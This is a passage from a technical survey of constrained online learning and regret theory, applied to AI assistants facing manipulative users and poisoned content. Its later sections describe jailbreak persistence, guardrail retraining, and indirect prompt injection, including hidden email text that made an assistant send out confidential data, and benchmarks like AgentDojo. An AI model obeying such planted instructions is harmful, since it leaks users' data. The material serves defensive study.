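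The hard part is deciding which policies to rule out. The comparator may break the constraint in many rounds, so the learner cannot discard a policy the first time it does so. It relies on running averages instead. With high probability, an action's average constraint value after $t$ rounds differs from its average over the whole game by at most

$$4\sqrt{\frac{\ln(TKm/\delta)}{t}} + \frac{C}{t} + \frac{C}{T},$$

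where $K$ is the number of actions, $m$ the number of constraints and $\delta$ the allowed chance of failure. The square-root term covers random noise, and the learner can compute it. The other two terms cover corruption. A learner that knew $C$ could allow for them as well. The algorithm leaves them out and does the following in each round:

1. It draws an action from its current mixed action and observes the rewards and constraint values of all the actions.
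2. It updates each action's average constraint value and subtracts the noise term, which gives an optimistic estimate.
3. It forms the set of all mixed actions whose optimistic estimate is 0 or less.
4. It shifts probability towards the actions that earned more, as in the weighting method, while staying inside this set.
5. It mixes in a small amount of the uniform distribution, with weight $1/T$.

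Because the estimates don't account for corruption, the set may exclude the best policy for a while. Suppose acting is dangerous in the first 1,000 of a million rounds and safe afterwards, with $\rho = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.01$. The best policy is "always act", but the algorithm excludes it from about round 306, when the noise term falls below 1, until about round 1,356, when enough safe rounds have brought the average down. Step 5 keeps the probability of acting from shrinking to almost nothing in the meantime, so the learner can return to acting quickly.

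The proof uses a mixture of the best policy and the policy with the safety margin, like the one behind the fractional guarantee. The weight on the best policy can now grow over time. In round $t$, the mixture is in the permitted set if this weight is

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\rho}{\rho + 2C/t}.$$

With $\rho = 0.2$ and $C = 60$:

| Round | Weight on the best policy |
|---|---|
| 100 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
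| 10,000 | 94% |
| 100,000 | 99% |

Stradi and colleagues compare the learner with a policy that changes only at rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each time, it switches to the mixture permitted at that round, which stays permitted afterwards. By step 5, the learner's regret against this policy is of order $\sqrt{T}$ times the number of switches, which is about $\log_2 T$. The mixture's reward is lower than the best policy's by at most $1-\alpha_t \le 2C/(\rho t)$ per round. A phase that starts at round $t$ lasts $t$ rounds, so the shortfall is at most $2C/\rho$ per phase and $(2C/\rho)\log_2 T$ over all phases.

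The violation bound follows from how fast the estimates improve. The noise terms add up to order $\sqrt{T}$, and the $C/t$ terms add up to about $C\ln T$. Unlike the regret bound, the violation bound does not get worse as the margin shrinks.

The constants are so large that over 1,000 rounds with $C = 60$ and $\rho = 0.2$, both explicit bounds exceed 1,000, so the figure of 92 above only illustrates the rate. Over a million rounds with the same $C$ and $\rho$, the regret is at most about 333,000 and the positive violation at most about 71,000. If "always act" earns a million, the learner is guaranteed about 667,000, four times the fractional guarantee. But the corruption term alone exceeds a million once about 2,500 rounds, or one in 400, have flipped. An adversary who controls 1% of the rounds can make the regret bound useless.

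When $C$ is that large, the algorithm still has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ against the fraction $\rho/(1+\rho)$ of the best reward. The bound on positive violation also grows with $C$, but more slowly. If 1% of a million rounds have flipped, the bound is about 386,000.

### When the learner sees only what it tries

The rates stay the same if the learner sees only the reward of the action it took but still sees every action's constraint value. They get worse if it sees only the constraint value of the action it took. An action's average then covers only the $N$ rounds in which the learner tried it, so the corruption error is $C/N$, however many rounds have passed.

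An adversary can exploit this by corrupting an action only when the learner is likely to take it. Suppose the learner takes an action in 1,000 of a million rounds, and the adversary shifts the action's constraint value by 1 in exactly those rounds. $C$ is only 1,000, but every observation of the action is wrong by 1. Under full feedback, the same corruption would move the action's average observed value by only 0.001.

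Stradi and colleagues respond by making the learner try every action, safe or not, about $T^{\beta}$ times before it begins to optimise. The regret is then of order $T^{\beta} + C\,T^{1-\beta}$, as long as $\beta$ is at least 1/2. With $\beta = 1/2$, the regret is of order $\sqrt{T} + C\sqrt{T}$, while the positive violation stays at order $\sqrt{T} + C$. The regret bound is useless once $C$ reaches $\sqrt{T}$, which is 1,000 over a million rounds.

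More exploration reduces regret but increases violation. With a million rounds and $C = 60$, ignoring constants, raising $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.65 cuts the regret from about 61,000 to about 15,500 but raises the violation from about 1,100 to about 8,000. Choosing the best $\beta$ requires a good guess at $C$, so the learner loses part of the advantage of not needing to know $C$.

Stradi and colleagues conjecture that some of the extra regret is necessary, but the question is open. They could not prove the conjecture because the hard cases mix random noise with deliberate corruption, and the standard lower-bound arguments handle only one or the other.

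### Counting changes in the rewards as well

Earlier work had a better rate for this kind of feedback but needed the rewards to be stable too. *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2024) gives regret and positive violation of order $\sqrt{T} + C$ for a learner that observes only the states and actions along its path. *Taming Adversarial Constraints in CMDPs* (2025), by the same five researchers, has the same rates.

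The 2024 method handles an unknown $C$ by running several copies of an algorithm that requires its value. Each copy assumes a different value, doubling from 2 to 4 to 8 and so on, so a million episodes require 20 copies. A copy may exclude the best policy if its assumed value is too low, or let in unsafe policies if it is too high. A master algorithm picks one copy per episode and scores it by its reward minus a large penalty on positive violation. Setting that penalty requires a lower bound on the safety margin.

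In this earlier work, $C$ is the larger of the corruption in the constraints and the corruption in the rewards. Suppose acting is always safe but earns 1 in half of 1,000 rounds and 0 in the other half. The reward corruption is then 500, so the bound is weak even though the constraint never changes. Under the 2026 definition, $C = 0$ and the regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$. The older bounds also grow with the square of the number of constraints, while the newer ones depend on it at most logarithmically. But if the rewards hardly change and feedback is limited, the older rate of $\sqrt{T} + C$ is better than the newer rate of $\sqrt{T} + C\sqrt{T}$.

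### A spending plan instead of a small C

A learner can also cope with large changes if it has some information about them in advance. *No-Regret Learning Under Adversarial Resource Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that has a budget and starts with a spending plan, while rewards and costs may change arbitrarily. The plan divides the total budget into an allowance $B_t$ for each round. Advertising platforms such as Meta and Google produce plans like this from forecasts of internet traffic. The learner may depart from the plan as long as it stays within the total budget, but the comparator must keep its expected spending within the allowance in every round.

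The regret is of order $\sqrt{T}/\rho_{\min}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $\rho_{\min}$ is the smallest allowance in the plan. If that allowance is tiny or zero, a modified method has regret of order $T^{3/4}$. This method uses a slightly smaller budget in each round to leave room for errors. If the comparator exceeds its allowances by small amounts, each unit of excess adds at most $1/\rho_{\min}$ to the regret bound.

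How useful this guarantee is depends on the plan. Suppose that in the earlier budget game, with 1,000 rounds, a budget of 500 and a cost of 1 per play, a play earns 0.5 in the first half and 1 in the second. An even plan allows spending 0.5 per round, so the best fixed policy plays half the time and earns 375. A plan that saves for the better half might allow 0.1 per round at first and 0.9 later. A fixed policy has to respect the smallest allowance, so under this plan it can play only a tenth of the time and earns 75.

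The uneven plan does help if the learner sees each round's reward and cost before it chooses. The method's guarantee is then relative to a policy that can change from round to round, and this policy earns 475 by using each allowance in full. If the learner must choose first, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret against such a policy.

### Never breaking the constraint

All these bounds allow some violation. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm that, with high probability, meets the constraints in expectation in every episode, including the first. The algorithm requires stochastic constraints and a starting policy that the learner knows to be strictly safe, but the rewards can still be adversarial.

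The algorithm mixes the starting policy with a more ambitious one. Let $d$ be the known margin of the starting policy, which may be much smaller than the best possible margin $\rho$. In each episode, the algorithm does the following:

1. It picks a promising policy using optimistic estimates, so that it does not rule out good policies too early.
2. It computes a pessimistic estimate $e$ of that policy's constraint value, allowing for everything it does not yet know.
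3. If $e$ is 0 or less, it follows the promising policy. Otherwise, it follows the starting policy with probability $\lambda = e/(e+d)$ and the promising one with probability $1-\lambda$.

The expected constraint value of the mixture is at most

$$\lambda(-d) + (1-\lambda)e = \frac{-ed + ed}{e+d} = 0.$$

For example, if $d = 0.2$ and the learner has no information about the new policy, so that $e = 1$, it can follow that policy one time in six. Once it has reduced $e$ to 0.1, it can follow the policy two times in three. With $d = 0.01$, it can at first follow the policy about one time in a hundred.

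The guarantee covers only the mixture as a whole, so an individual document may still leak when the learner follows the new policy.

The learner can also start without a known safe policy if it may violate the constraints to some extent while it looks for one. Stradi and colleagues bound the total violation at order $1/\rho^4$, which does not grow with the number of episodes. Ignoring constants, the bound is 625 for $\rho = 0.2$ but 100 million for $\rho = 0.01$.

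They also proved that an algorithm must give up some reward to be almost perfectly safe. If its positive violation grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$, its regret must be of order at least $\sqrt{T}/\rho$ in some cases. For example, suppose a profitable action's constraint value is either exactly 0 or $1/\sqrt{T}$. The learner cannot reliably distinguish the two cases from $T$ rounds of noisy observations. To be safe in both, it has to play the safe action with probability about $1/(\rho\sqrt{T})$ in every round. Over a million rounds with $\rho = 0.2$, it would lose the profitable action's reward in about 5,000 rounds.

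### The cost of a cautious starting policy

The 2024 algorithm's regret bound was of order $\sqrt{T}/d^2$ for margins below 1, far above this lower bound when $d$ is small. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, first showed that the same algorithm's regret is in fact of order $\sqrt{T}/d$. The mixing rule implies that $\lambda d = (1-\lambda)e$, so the learner falls back on the starting policy often only when it is also following uncertain policies, and following them reduces the uncertainty.

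A second algorithm in the same paper reduces the regret further, to order $\sqrt{T}/\rho + 1/(d\rho)$. It first searches for a policy with a larger margin, using the mixing rule to stay safe during the search. It keeps an optimistic estimate of the largest possible margin and a pessimistic estimate of the current candidate's margin. When the pessimistic estimate is at least half the optimistic one, the candidate becomes the new starting policy, with a margin of at least $\rho/2$. The search takes on the order of $1/(d\rho)$ episodes.

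Suppose $d = 0.001$ and $\rho = 0.1$. Over a million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound of $\sqrt{T}/d$ is a million, which is useless. The new bound is 20,000, with 10,000 for the search and 10,000 for the learning that follows.

Zuo and Stradi also proved that no algorithm that stays safe in every episode can improve on this rate, apart from logarithmic factors. To prove this for the search term, they consider two profitable actions, one with a large margin and one unsafe, and the learner does not know which is which. A mixture that is safe in either case can give the two actions a combined probability of only about $d/\rho$, or 1% in the example. Each observation of either action gives information of order $\rho^2$, so the learner gains about $d\rho$ per episode. It therefore needs about $1/(d\rho)$ episodes to tell the actions apart, and it follows the unprofitable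 starting policy in nearly all of them.

These results depend on the constraints being stochastic. An adversary could make a candidate look safe throughout the search and make it dangerous afterwards.

### When a learner that must never err cannot learn

A known safe policy is not always enough. In *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, Sridharan and Yoo (2024) require every action the learner takes to be safe, with high probability, under a fixed rule that the learner doesn't know. An adversary sets the rewards and the context, such as the text of a request, and the learner sees the context before it acts. The learner starts with a set of actions that are safe whatever the rule and the context. After each action, it gets a noisy measurement of that action's constraint value.

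Learning stalls if the safe actions reveal too little about the others. Ignoring contexts, suppose there is a set of safe actions with these two properties:

- Even if the learner knew their constraint values exactly, every action outside the set could still be unsafe under some rule that fits those values.
- The best action in the set earns at least $c$ less per round than the best safe action overall.

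The learner can then never justify leaving the set, so its regret is at least $cT$. For example, an assistant may know that declining is safe, but it can't learn whether refunds are allowed by declining. If some plausible rule forbids refunds, the assistant has to decline every request. If refunds are in fact safe and each earns 1, its regret after 1,000 requests is 1,000.

Sridharan and Yoo identify two situations in which learning can continue. In the first, the learner can identify the rule by trying safe actions. With finitely many actions, this works if any two candidate rules give clearly different constraint values for some action in the starting set, because the learner can try such actions until only one rule remains.

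In the other, the learner can try risky actions on a small scale. Suppose an action is a list of $n$ numbers, its constraint value is a weighted sum of those numbers minus a limit $b$, and the starting set contains every action of size up to $b$. Small actions are then safe in every direction, and their measured values show how quickly larger ones would approach the limit. When the rewards are also weighted sums, the regret is of order $(n/b)\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier result was of order $T^{2/3}$. If $b = 0$, the starting set contains only the action 0, which has the same constraint value under every rule, so the learner can't find out which other actions are safe.

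The mixing rule works in much the same way. The expected constraint value of a mixture is a weighted sum of the probabilities, so a small probability of a risky policy counts as a small trial, and the margin $d$ takes the place of $b$. But this works only if safety means safety in expectation. A learner that sends a file with a probability of one in a hundred still sends the whole file when it does. If no single leak is acceptable, the learner needs harmless actions from which it can still learn where the danger is.

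Sridharan and Yoo prove that much of this difficulty disappears if the total violation only has to grow more slowly than $T$. The learner can then take any action that some plausible rule allows and learn from its mistakes.

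## Which assumptions of the theory hold for a deployed assistant

These results are theorems about a repeated game, so they apply to an AI assistant only as far as its situation matches the game. No published paper appears to make the full comparison. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) comes closest. It uses adversarial online learning to decide when a language model should decline to answer, and it cites the work on long-term constraints. The broader comparison in this table is an inference.

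| Assumption in the model | Counterpart for an assistant | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The learner updates after every round | The model, its filters and the developer who retrains them | Rarely |
| The learner acts before it knows the constraint value | The assistant reads a request but may not know what acting on it will cause | Mostly |
| The adversary may choose any sequence | Manipulative users, authors of untrusted content, ordinary change | Yes |
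| The learner observes its own violations | Complaints, audits, automatic checks | Often not |
| Safe rounds offset unsafe ones | Spending limits, error rates | For budgets, but not for irreversible harm |
| Every round's reward counts | The value of helping users | For honest users only |
| Some policy is safe in every round | Refusing, or asking a person | Usually |
| The comparator faces the same sequence as the learner | Users who behave the same whatever the assistant does | Not if users react |

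Slow updates and missing feedback weaken the guarantees but not the impossibility result, which holds even for a learner with instant updates and full feedback.

### The learner is partly the developer

Most assistants do not change their weights between requests. Such an assistant is a fixed policy, and nothing limits its regret against a better one. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes the resulting imbalance, in which attackers keep learning about a deployed defence that learns nothing about them.

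The developer can learn on the assistant's behalf. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) follows a guardrail, a small model that screens conversations, through six rounds of retraining in production. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) compared guardrails with and without such updates over successive waves of attacks. Performance within a wave improved with updates and stayed flat without them, although prompts in Base64 or Zulu took more updating than others.

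The delay between updates has a cost. If the developer updates after every $\tau$ requests, each batch is effectively one round with up to $\tau$ units at stake, so regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ becomes

$$\tau\sqrt{T/\tau} = \sqrt{\tau T}.$$

For one million requests, ignoring constants, the figure is 1,000 with an update after every request, 100,000 with an update after every 10,000 requests, and about 408,000 with only six batches.

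Some defences update faster. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (2025) tests one that learns while an attacker is still rewriting a prompt. As the rewriting continued, the model's output drifted from refusals towards answers under a fixed defence, but stayed closer to refusals under the updating one.

A developer can also train an assistant against simulated attackers before release. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) treats this training as a zero-sum game and proves that, at an equilibrium, the assistant responds safely to any input from the attackers in the game. But the theorem does not guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium.

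### Violations that nobody reports

The guarantees in earlier sections require the learner to see at least the constraint value of the action it took. An assistant that emails a private file to the wrong person may never find out that it did so.

Without this feedback, a learner can fail even if the constraint never changes. Suppose acting earns 1 and has a constraint value of either +1 in every round or −1 in every round, while holding earns 0 and has a value of $-\rho$. A learner that never observes constraint values behaves the same way in both cases. If it acts in a fraction $a$ of the rounds, its regret in the safe case is $(1-a)T$ and its net violation in the dangerous case is $[(1+\rho)a-\rho]T$. Therefore

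$$(1+\rho)R_{\text{safe}} + V_{\text{dangerous}} = T.$$

With $T = 1{,}000$ and $\rho = 0.2$, a learner that keeps its net violation at or below 0 can act at most one time in six, and its regret is at least 833.

Random audits help. If the developer checks a random fraction $q$ of requests and weights each result by $1/q$, the estimates are right on average, but the error terms grow by a factor of about $1/\sqrt{q}$. Auditing 1% of requests therefore makes the error terms about ten times as large. Complaints are a poor substitute because they are not a random sample, and a manipulative user who got what they wanted has no reason to complain.

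### Harms that cannot be offset

Net violation is a suitable measure for a monthly spending limit, but not for an assistant that can delete backups. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) instead counts unauthorised irreversible tool calls, a number that can only go up. Its method also keeps a running total of attack risk and halts the agent when that total reaches a threshold. It can also reduce the agent's permissions in steps, down to read-only access.

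Positive violation rules out offsetting, but it is still a sum, so a total of 100 could mean 100 complete breaches or 1,000 minor ones. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, prove a similar point about fine-tuning, where developers often limit the average loss of safety across a set of test prompts. Suppose the limit on the average is 0.1 and any loss above 0.5 is unacceptable. A model could meet the limit while losing slightly more than 0.5 on 19% of the prompts and nothing on the rest. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore limit the share of prompts on which the loss exceeds the threshold.

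*AgentBoundary* (2026), a test of agents that use tools, records whether the agent completed the task separately from whether it proposed or carried out a forbidden side effect, so completing more tasks cannot make up for a breach.

### Whose reward counts

Ordinary regret counts the reward from every request, including an attacker's. Suppose attackers send 100 of 1,000 requests, and acting on any request earns a reward of 1. An assistant that refuses exactly those 100 has a regret of 100 compared with always acting. If only rewards from honest users' requests count, its regret is 0. Refusing 100 honest requests instead gives a regret of 100 under either count.

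This change can remove the conflict between regret and violation. In the two-branch example, suppose every dangerous request comes from an attacker and earns nothing. The assistant can hold until it sees a safe request and act from the next round on. It then loses one round's reward in branch A and nothing in branch B. The conflict remains if honest users also make dangerous requests, such as when an employee asks the assistant to send a confidential report to a mistyped address. Attackers can also mix their requests in with honest ones, and an assistant cannot always tell the two apart.

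*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that does not need to tell honest inputs from adversarial ones. Honest inputs are drawn at random, and an adversary may insert any number of others. For each input, the learner predicts a yes-or-no label or abstains. Wrong predictions count as errors on every input, but abstentions count only on honest ones.

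For example, suppose a company allows refunds up to a limit that the assistant isn't told. After each request, the assistant is told whether that refund was allowed. If it had to make a prediction every time, an attacker could keep choosing amounts in the middle of the uncertain range and make it wrong about half the time. If it instead abstains on any amount between the largest refund shown to be allowed and the smallest shown to be forbidden, it makes no wrong predictions. After $n$ honest requests, the next one falls in this gap with probability at most $2/(n+1)$, because it has to be the closest of the $n+1$ honest amounts to the limit, from above or below. Over 1,000 honest requests, the assistant abstains on an average of at most about 14, however many requests the attacker adds.

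For more complex rules, Goel and colleagues obtain an error of order $d^2\log T$ when the learner knows the distribution of honest inputs. Here $d$ is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how varied the possible rules are. The learner does not need labels for inputs on which it abstains, but it needs a correct label after every prediction, so the result does not help with unreported violations.

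### Refusal is not always safe

Many of the guarantees require a policy that is safe in every round. For an assistant, this policy is usually "always decline", but declining can also do harm. A user who describes an overdose needs to be told to call for help, and an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable.

Suppose that on one request, declining has a constraint value of +0.3 and acting has −0.2, where a positive value is a violation. On another, acting has +1 and declining has −0.2. A policy that acts with a fixed probability $p$ is safe on the first request only if $p$ is at least 0.6, and on the second only if $p$ is at most 1/6. No such policy is safe on both, so there is no always-safe comparator. The safety margin is about −0.15, so the guarantees that need a positive margin do not apply. A policy that depends on the request could be safe on both if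 the assistant can tell the two requests apart.

In tasks with several steps, the agent also has to avoid getting stuck. *AgentBoundary* defines a safe next action as one that respects the rules and still leaves a way to complete the task. By this definition, an agent can make an unsafe choice before it breaks any rule.

### When users react to what the assistant did

Regret compares the learner with a fixed policy on the sequence that actually occurred. If users react to the assistant, a different policy would have produced a different sequence. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, make this explicit by letting the payoff in round $t$ depend on all the actions so far. In terms of rewards, ordinary regret is

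$$\max_y \sum_{t=1}^T f_t(x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},y) - \sum_{t=1}^T f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t).$$

The first sum describes an impossible situation, in which the learner plays $y$ in every round while the adversary reacts as if it had played $x_1, x_2$ and so on. Policy regret replaces this with what the learner would really have earned by always playing $y$:

$$\max_y \sum_{t=1}^T f_t(y,\dots,y) - \sum_{t=1}^T f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t).$$

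Suppose a user sends 1,000 requests and pushes harder against the rules after each concession. Let $k$ be the number of concessions so far, counted up to 10.

- Refusing the improper part of a request earns $0.8 - 0.08k$ and has a constraint value of 0. The reward falls because less of each request is legitimate work.
- Conceding earns 0.1 more than refusing and has a constraint value of $0.1k$.

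The table compares three assistants with the best always-safe policy, first on the requests that arrived and then on the requests that would have arrived under that policy.

| Assistant | Reward | Positive violation | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | 800 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Concedes ten times, then refuses | 5 | 4.5 | −1 | 795 |
| Always concedes | 104 | 994.5 | −100 | 696 |

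The second assistant does well on both usual measures, with an ordinary regret of −1 and a violation of 4.5, but it has lost nearly all the reward it could have earned. After ten concessions, no safe policy could earn anything from this user, so ordinary regret no longer includes the loss. The assistant that always refuses has a regret of 100, because conceding to 1,000 mild requests would have been safe and earned 900. In reality, the requests would not have stayed mild. Real assistants can also give way under pressure. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that models that first refused a harmful request became more likely to comply when the user persisted.

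Policy regret is a better measure here, but no learner can keep it sublinear against every adversary with unlimited memory. To prove this, Arora, Dekel and Tewari use an adversary that reacts only to the first action. The adversary picks in advance an action that the learner plays first with some probability $p > 0$. If the learner plays it first, every action earns 0 in all later rounds. Otherwise, every action earns 1. Always playing a different action would have earned 1 in each later round, so the expected policy regret over $T$ rounds is about $pT$. With two actions, the adversary can pick the one the learner is more likely to play first, which makes the expected policy regret about 500 or more over 1,000 rounds. The ordinary regret is 0, because all actions earn the same in any given round. An assistant that reveals a password once is in a similar position if nobody can change the password.

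Sublinear policy regret is possible if the adversary remembers only the last $m$ rounds. The learner keeps the same action for a block of $\tau$ rounds, with $\tau > m$, and then updates on the block's average reward. Only the first $m$ rounds of each block still depend on the previous action. If the underlying algorithm has regret $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds, the policy regret is at most

$$\tau R(T/\tau) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau.$$

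With $R(J) = \sqrt{J}$, a million requests, $m = 10$ and blocks of 1,000, this is about 42,600. But the learner has to try a lenient policy for a whole block to find out how users respond to it. Bounded memory is also a doubtful assumption when attackers can share a successful prompt online, although recent work such as *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) still relies on it.

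In *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) proved that in some cases any learner with sublinear regret of one kind has linear regret of the other. They argue that this may be rare in practice, because most opponents pursue their own interests and are not trying to maximise the learner's regret. If both sides use low-regret algorithms that react only gradually to recent events, policy regret is also low. A fraudster is self-interested but need not use such an algorithm.

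A reactive environment can cause linear regret even without constraints or a malicious user. In an assistance game, a person and an assistant share a goal that only the person knows, and the person signals it through their actions. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) proves that regret can be linear if there are more goals than signals and the goals can change in response to what the pair has learned. With three signals, regret is at least a quarter of $T$ in some games.

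The impossibility result also holds for policy regret. The adversary in the two-branch example ignores what the learner does, so the two kinds of regret are equal there.

### Learning when a language model should decline

Lee and colleagues' algorithm, ExAUL, releases a language model's answer if its confidence score reaches a threshold, and otherwise replies "I don't know". The score ranges from 0 to 1 and can be based, for example, on how well the answer agrees with five others sampled from the same model. An adversary chooses the questions and may react to ExAUL's past decisions. Users rate only the answers they receive.

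The aim is for at most a fraction $\alpha$ of released answers to be wrong. A wrong answer has a constraint value of $1-\alpha$, a right answer has $-\alpha$, and declining has 0. The sum of these values, $V_T$, is a net violation, so with $\alpha = 0.1$, nine right answers offset one wrong one.

ExAUL combines this constraint with the cost of declining in a single loss, using a weight $\lambda = \sqrt{T}$:

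| Outcome | Loss | Value for T = 10,000 and α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer | $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ | 0.99 |
| Declined | $(1+\lambda\alpha)/(1+\lambda)$ | 0.11 |

With these numbers, releasing an answer has the lower expected loss when its chance of being wrong is below 11%. Each round then goes as follows:

1. ExAUL draws a threshold from 1,000 candidates, with probability proportional to their weights.
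2. It releases the answer or declines, and works out the loss from the user's rating.
3. It assigns this loss to every threshold that would have led to the same decision.
4. It divides the loss by the total probability of those thresholds plus a small constant, to correct for how often it sees each outcome.
5. It updates the weights with the result, as in the weighting method described earlier.

Because of step 3, the regret is of order $\sqrt{T\ln 1000}$, the same as with full feedback. A standard bandit algorithm updates only the threshold it drew, and its regret bound is about $\sqrt{1000} \approx 32$ times as large.

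To turn this into a bound on wrong answers, compare ExAUL with the threshold that always declines. Let $N$ be the number of answers released. After multiplying by $1+\lambda$, the total loss of always declining is $T + \lambda\alpha T$, and ExAUL's total is $(T-N) + \lambda(V_T + \alpha T)$. The difference is at most $(1+\lambda)R_T$, so

$$V_T \;\le\; \frac{N + (1+\lambda)R_T}{\lambda},$$

which is of order $\sqrt{T}$. This bound keeps its meaning when users react, because always declining has the same loss whatever they do.

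The guarantee of usefulness is much weaker. Comparing ExAUL with the best fixed threshold in the same way multiplies the regret by $1+\lambda$, so the bound on unnecessary refusals is of order $T$ and therefore uninformative. An assistant that declined every question would also satisfy the bound on wrong answers.

That bound is loose over realistic periods too. For 30,000 questions, with a target error rate of 5% and a 5% chance of failure, it allows an error rate of about 12.5% if ExAUL answers every question and about 19% if it answers half.

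In the experiments, ExAUL did much better than its bound. This table gives error rates among released answers for 30,000 items from Natural Questions, a question-answering benchmark, with a target of 20%:

| Method | GPT-5.4 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Never declines | 28.2% | 44.8% |
| Standard bandit algorithm | 24.6% | 34.4% |
| ExAUL | 18.1% | 19.9% |
| Full feedback | 16.6% | 17.2% |

A smaller model supplied the ratings and agreed with human annotators about 92% of the time. When Lee and colleagues randomly marked 20% of wrong answers as right, ExAUL's error rate rose to 19.5% for GPT-5.4 and 22.3% for Llama. Attackers would not hide violations at random, so this test is weak evidence about deliberate concealment.

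In another test, the adversary was a language model that saw ExAUL's past decisions and chose questions to cause mistakes. It began with hard questions, which made ExAUL decline more often, and then mixed in easy questions on which the answering model had little confidence. ExAUL still kept the error rate below its 20% target over 15,000 questions. This adversary was weaker than the one in the theorem because it did not know the algorithm or the confidence scores.

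Results also depend on the data and the confidence score. When Lee and colleagues mixed Natural Questions with TriviaQA, an easier benchmark, the overall error rate met a 10% target as long as most questions were easy, but the error rate on the harder questions stayed at about 16–21%. Users who ask hard questions may therefore get more errors than the target suggests. In addition, 44.5% of GPT-5.4's answers on Natural Questions shared the highest confidence score, and 14.8% of these were wrong. No threshold can separate these wrong answers from the correct ones with the same score, so for any target below 14.8% the algorithm moves towards declining everything.

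The experiments measured wrong answers to factual questions. They did not test leaks or harmful tool calls, where feedback is scarcer and offsetting is harder to justify.

### Guarantees that need a checker or a fallback

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, object to guarantees that hold only for the long-run average. Their example is a hospital whose clinical assistant keeps learning from local data. Under a contract, the share of released answers that fail an automatic check may never exceed 5%. A cluster of early failures breaks the contract even if later answers are good.

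The method keeps a running score for each of 15 confidence thresholds. The score rises when an answer that meets the threshold passes the check and falls when one fails. The method certifies a threshold when its score is so high that an unsafe threshold would rarely reach it. It then uses the most permissive certified threshold, or releases nothing if no threshold is certified. With a 5% limit and an error parameter of 0.05, the formula requires about 2,240 passes in a row to certify a first threshold.

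With high probability, the share of failures among $N$ released answers then stays below 5% plus a term of order $1/\sqrt{N}$ at all times. The extra term is still large after the first few hundred answers. The guarantee also assumes that the score ranks answers correctly by risk and that conditions change only gradually, and it covers only the harms the check detects. In the experiments, which included 16 kinds of adversarial shift, this was the only one of ten methods that stayed valid and still released answers in every setting. If the check finishes before release, the hospital could withhold the answers that fail, so the method is most useful when results arrive later. *CORA* (2026) applies a related idea to agents that operate a phone, and keeps the rate of harmful actions within a limit the user sets.

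Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning*, do guarantee both low regret and a limit on failures, for a router that sends each prompt to one of several language models. The router aims to keep costs low while satisfying the user on at least a share $1-\epsilon$ of requests, with high probability. As in the primal-dual methods, it penalizes dissatisfaction, and the penalty rises when satisfaction falls behind the target. It also aims slightly above the target to allow for chance variation. Its cost regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, once $T$ is large enough.

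This is possible because there is no adversary. Prompts are independent draws from one distribution, the user's preferences never change, and the router receives feedback on every response. One fallback model also has a known satisfaction rate above the target, which serves as the safety margin. Even so, for 1,000 requests and a 5% chance of failure, the formula for the extra allowance gives 0.47, which would raise an 80% target above 100%. If an attacker could choose prompts on which the fallback fails, neither the regret bound nor the satisfaction guarantee would hold.

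## From 2023: tests of assistants against manipulative users and poisoned tool outputs

Lee and colleagues' experiments measured wrong answers, not leaks or harmful tool calls. Evidence on leaks and harmful calls comes mostly from security research, in which people or programs try to make an assistant break its rules. Some act as manipulative users, and others plant text in untrusted content, an attack called indirect prompt injection.

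### Early attacks and AgentDojo

Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in 2023. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, credit this work and an earlier paper by Perez and Ribeiro (2022) with formalising the difference between direct and indirect attacks. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, describes a flaw found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in mid-2025 that let hidden text in an email make the assistant send out confidential data without the user clicking anything.

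The benchmark AgentDojo followed in 2024. It gives an agent ordinary office-style tasks and plants an instruction in the data that the agent has to read. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, use it with the three measures that are now common:

- The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's task.
- Utility under attack is the share of attacked runs in which the agent still finishes the user's task.
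- Benign utility is the share of runs without an attack in which the agent finishes the user's task.

All three are needed because an agent can resist attacks by stopping work whenever a document looks suspicious, but it then fails to complete the user's task.

In the theory's terms, a successful attack is a violation and an unfinished task is lost reward. But these tests neither confirm nor refute the impossibility theorem, which concerns the worst sequence that any learner could face. A test runs one particular system, usually with fixed weights, on the attacks that somebody found. A low attack success rate may only mean that nobody found a better attack, and a high one may come from a weakness that another system lacks. The causes of failure also differ. The learner in the two-branch example fails because it can't foresee the later rounds, even if it sees exactly how dangerous each action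 is, whereas an agent that follows an injected instruction has mistaken text it was asked to read for an instruction.

### Poisoned content in late 2026

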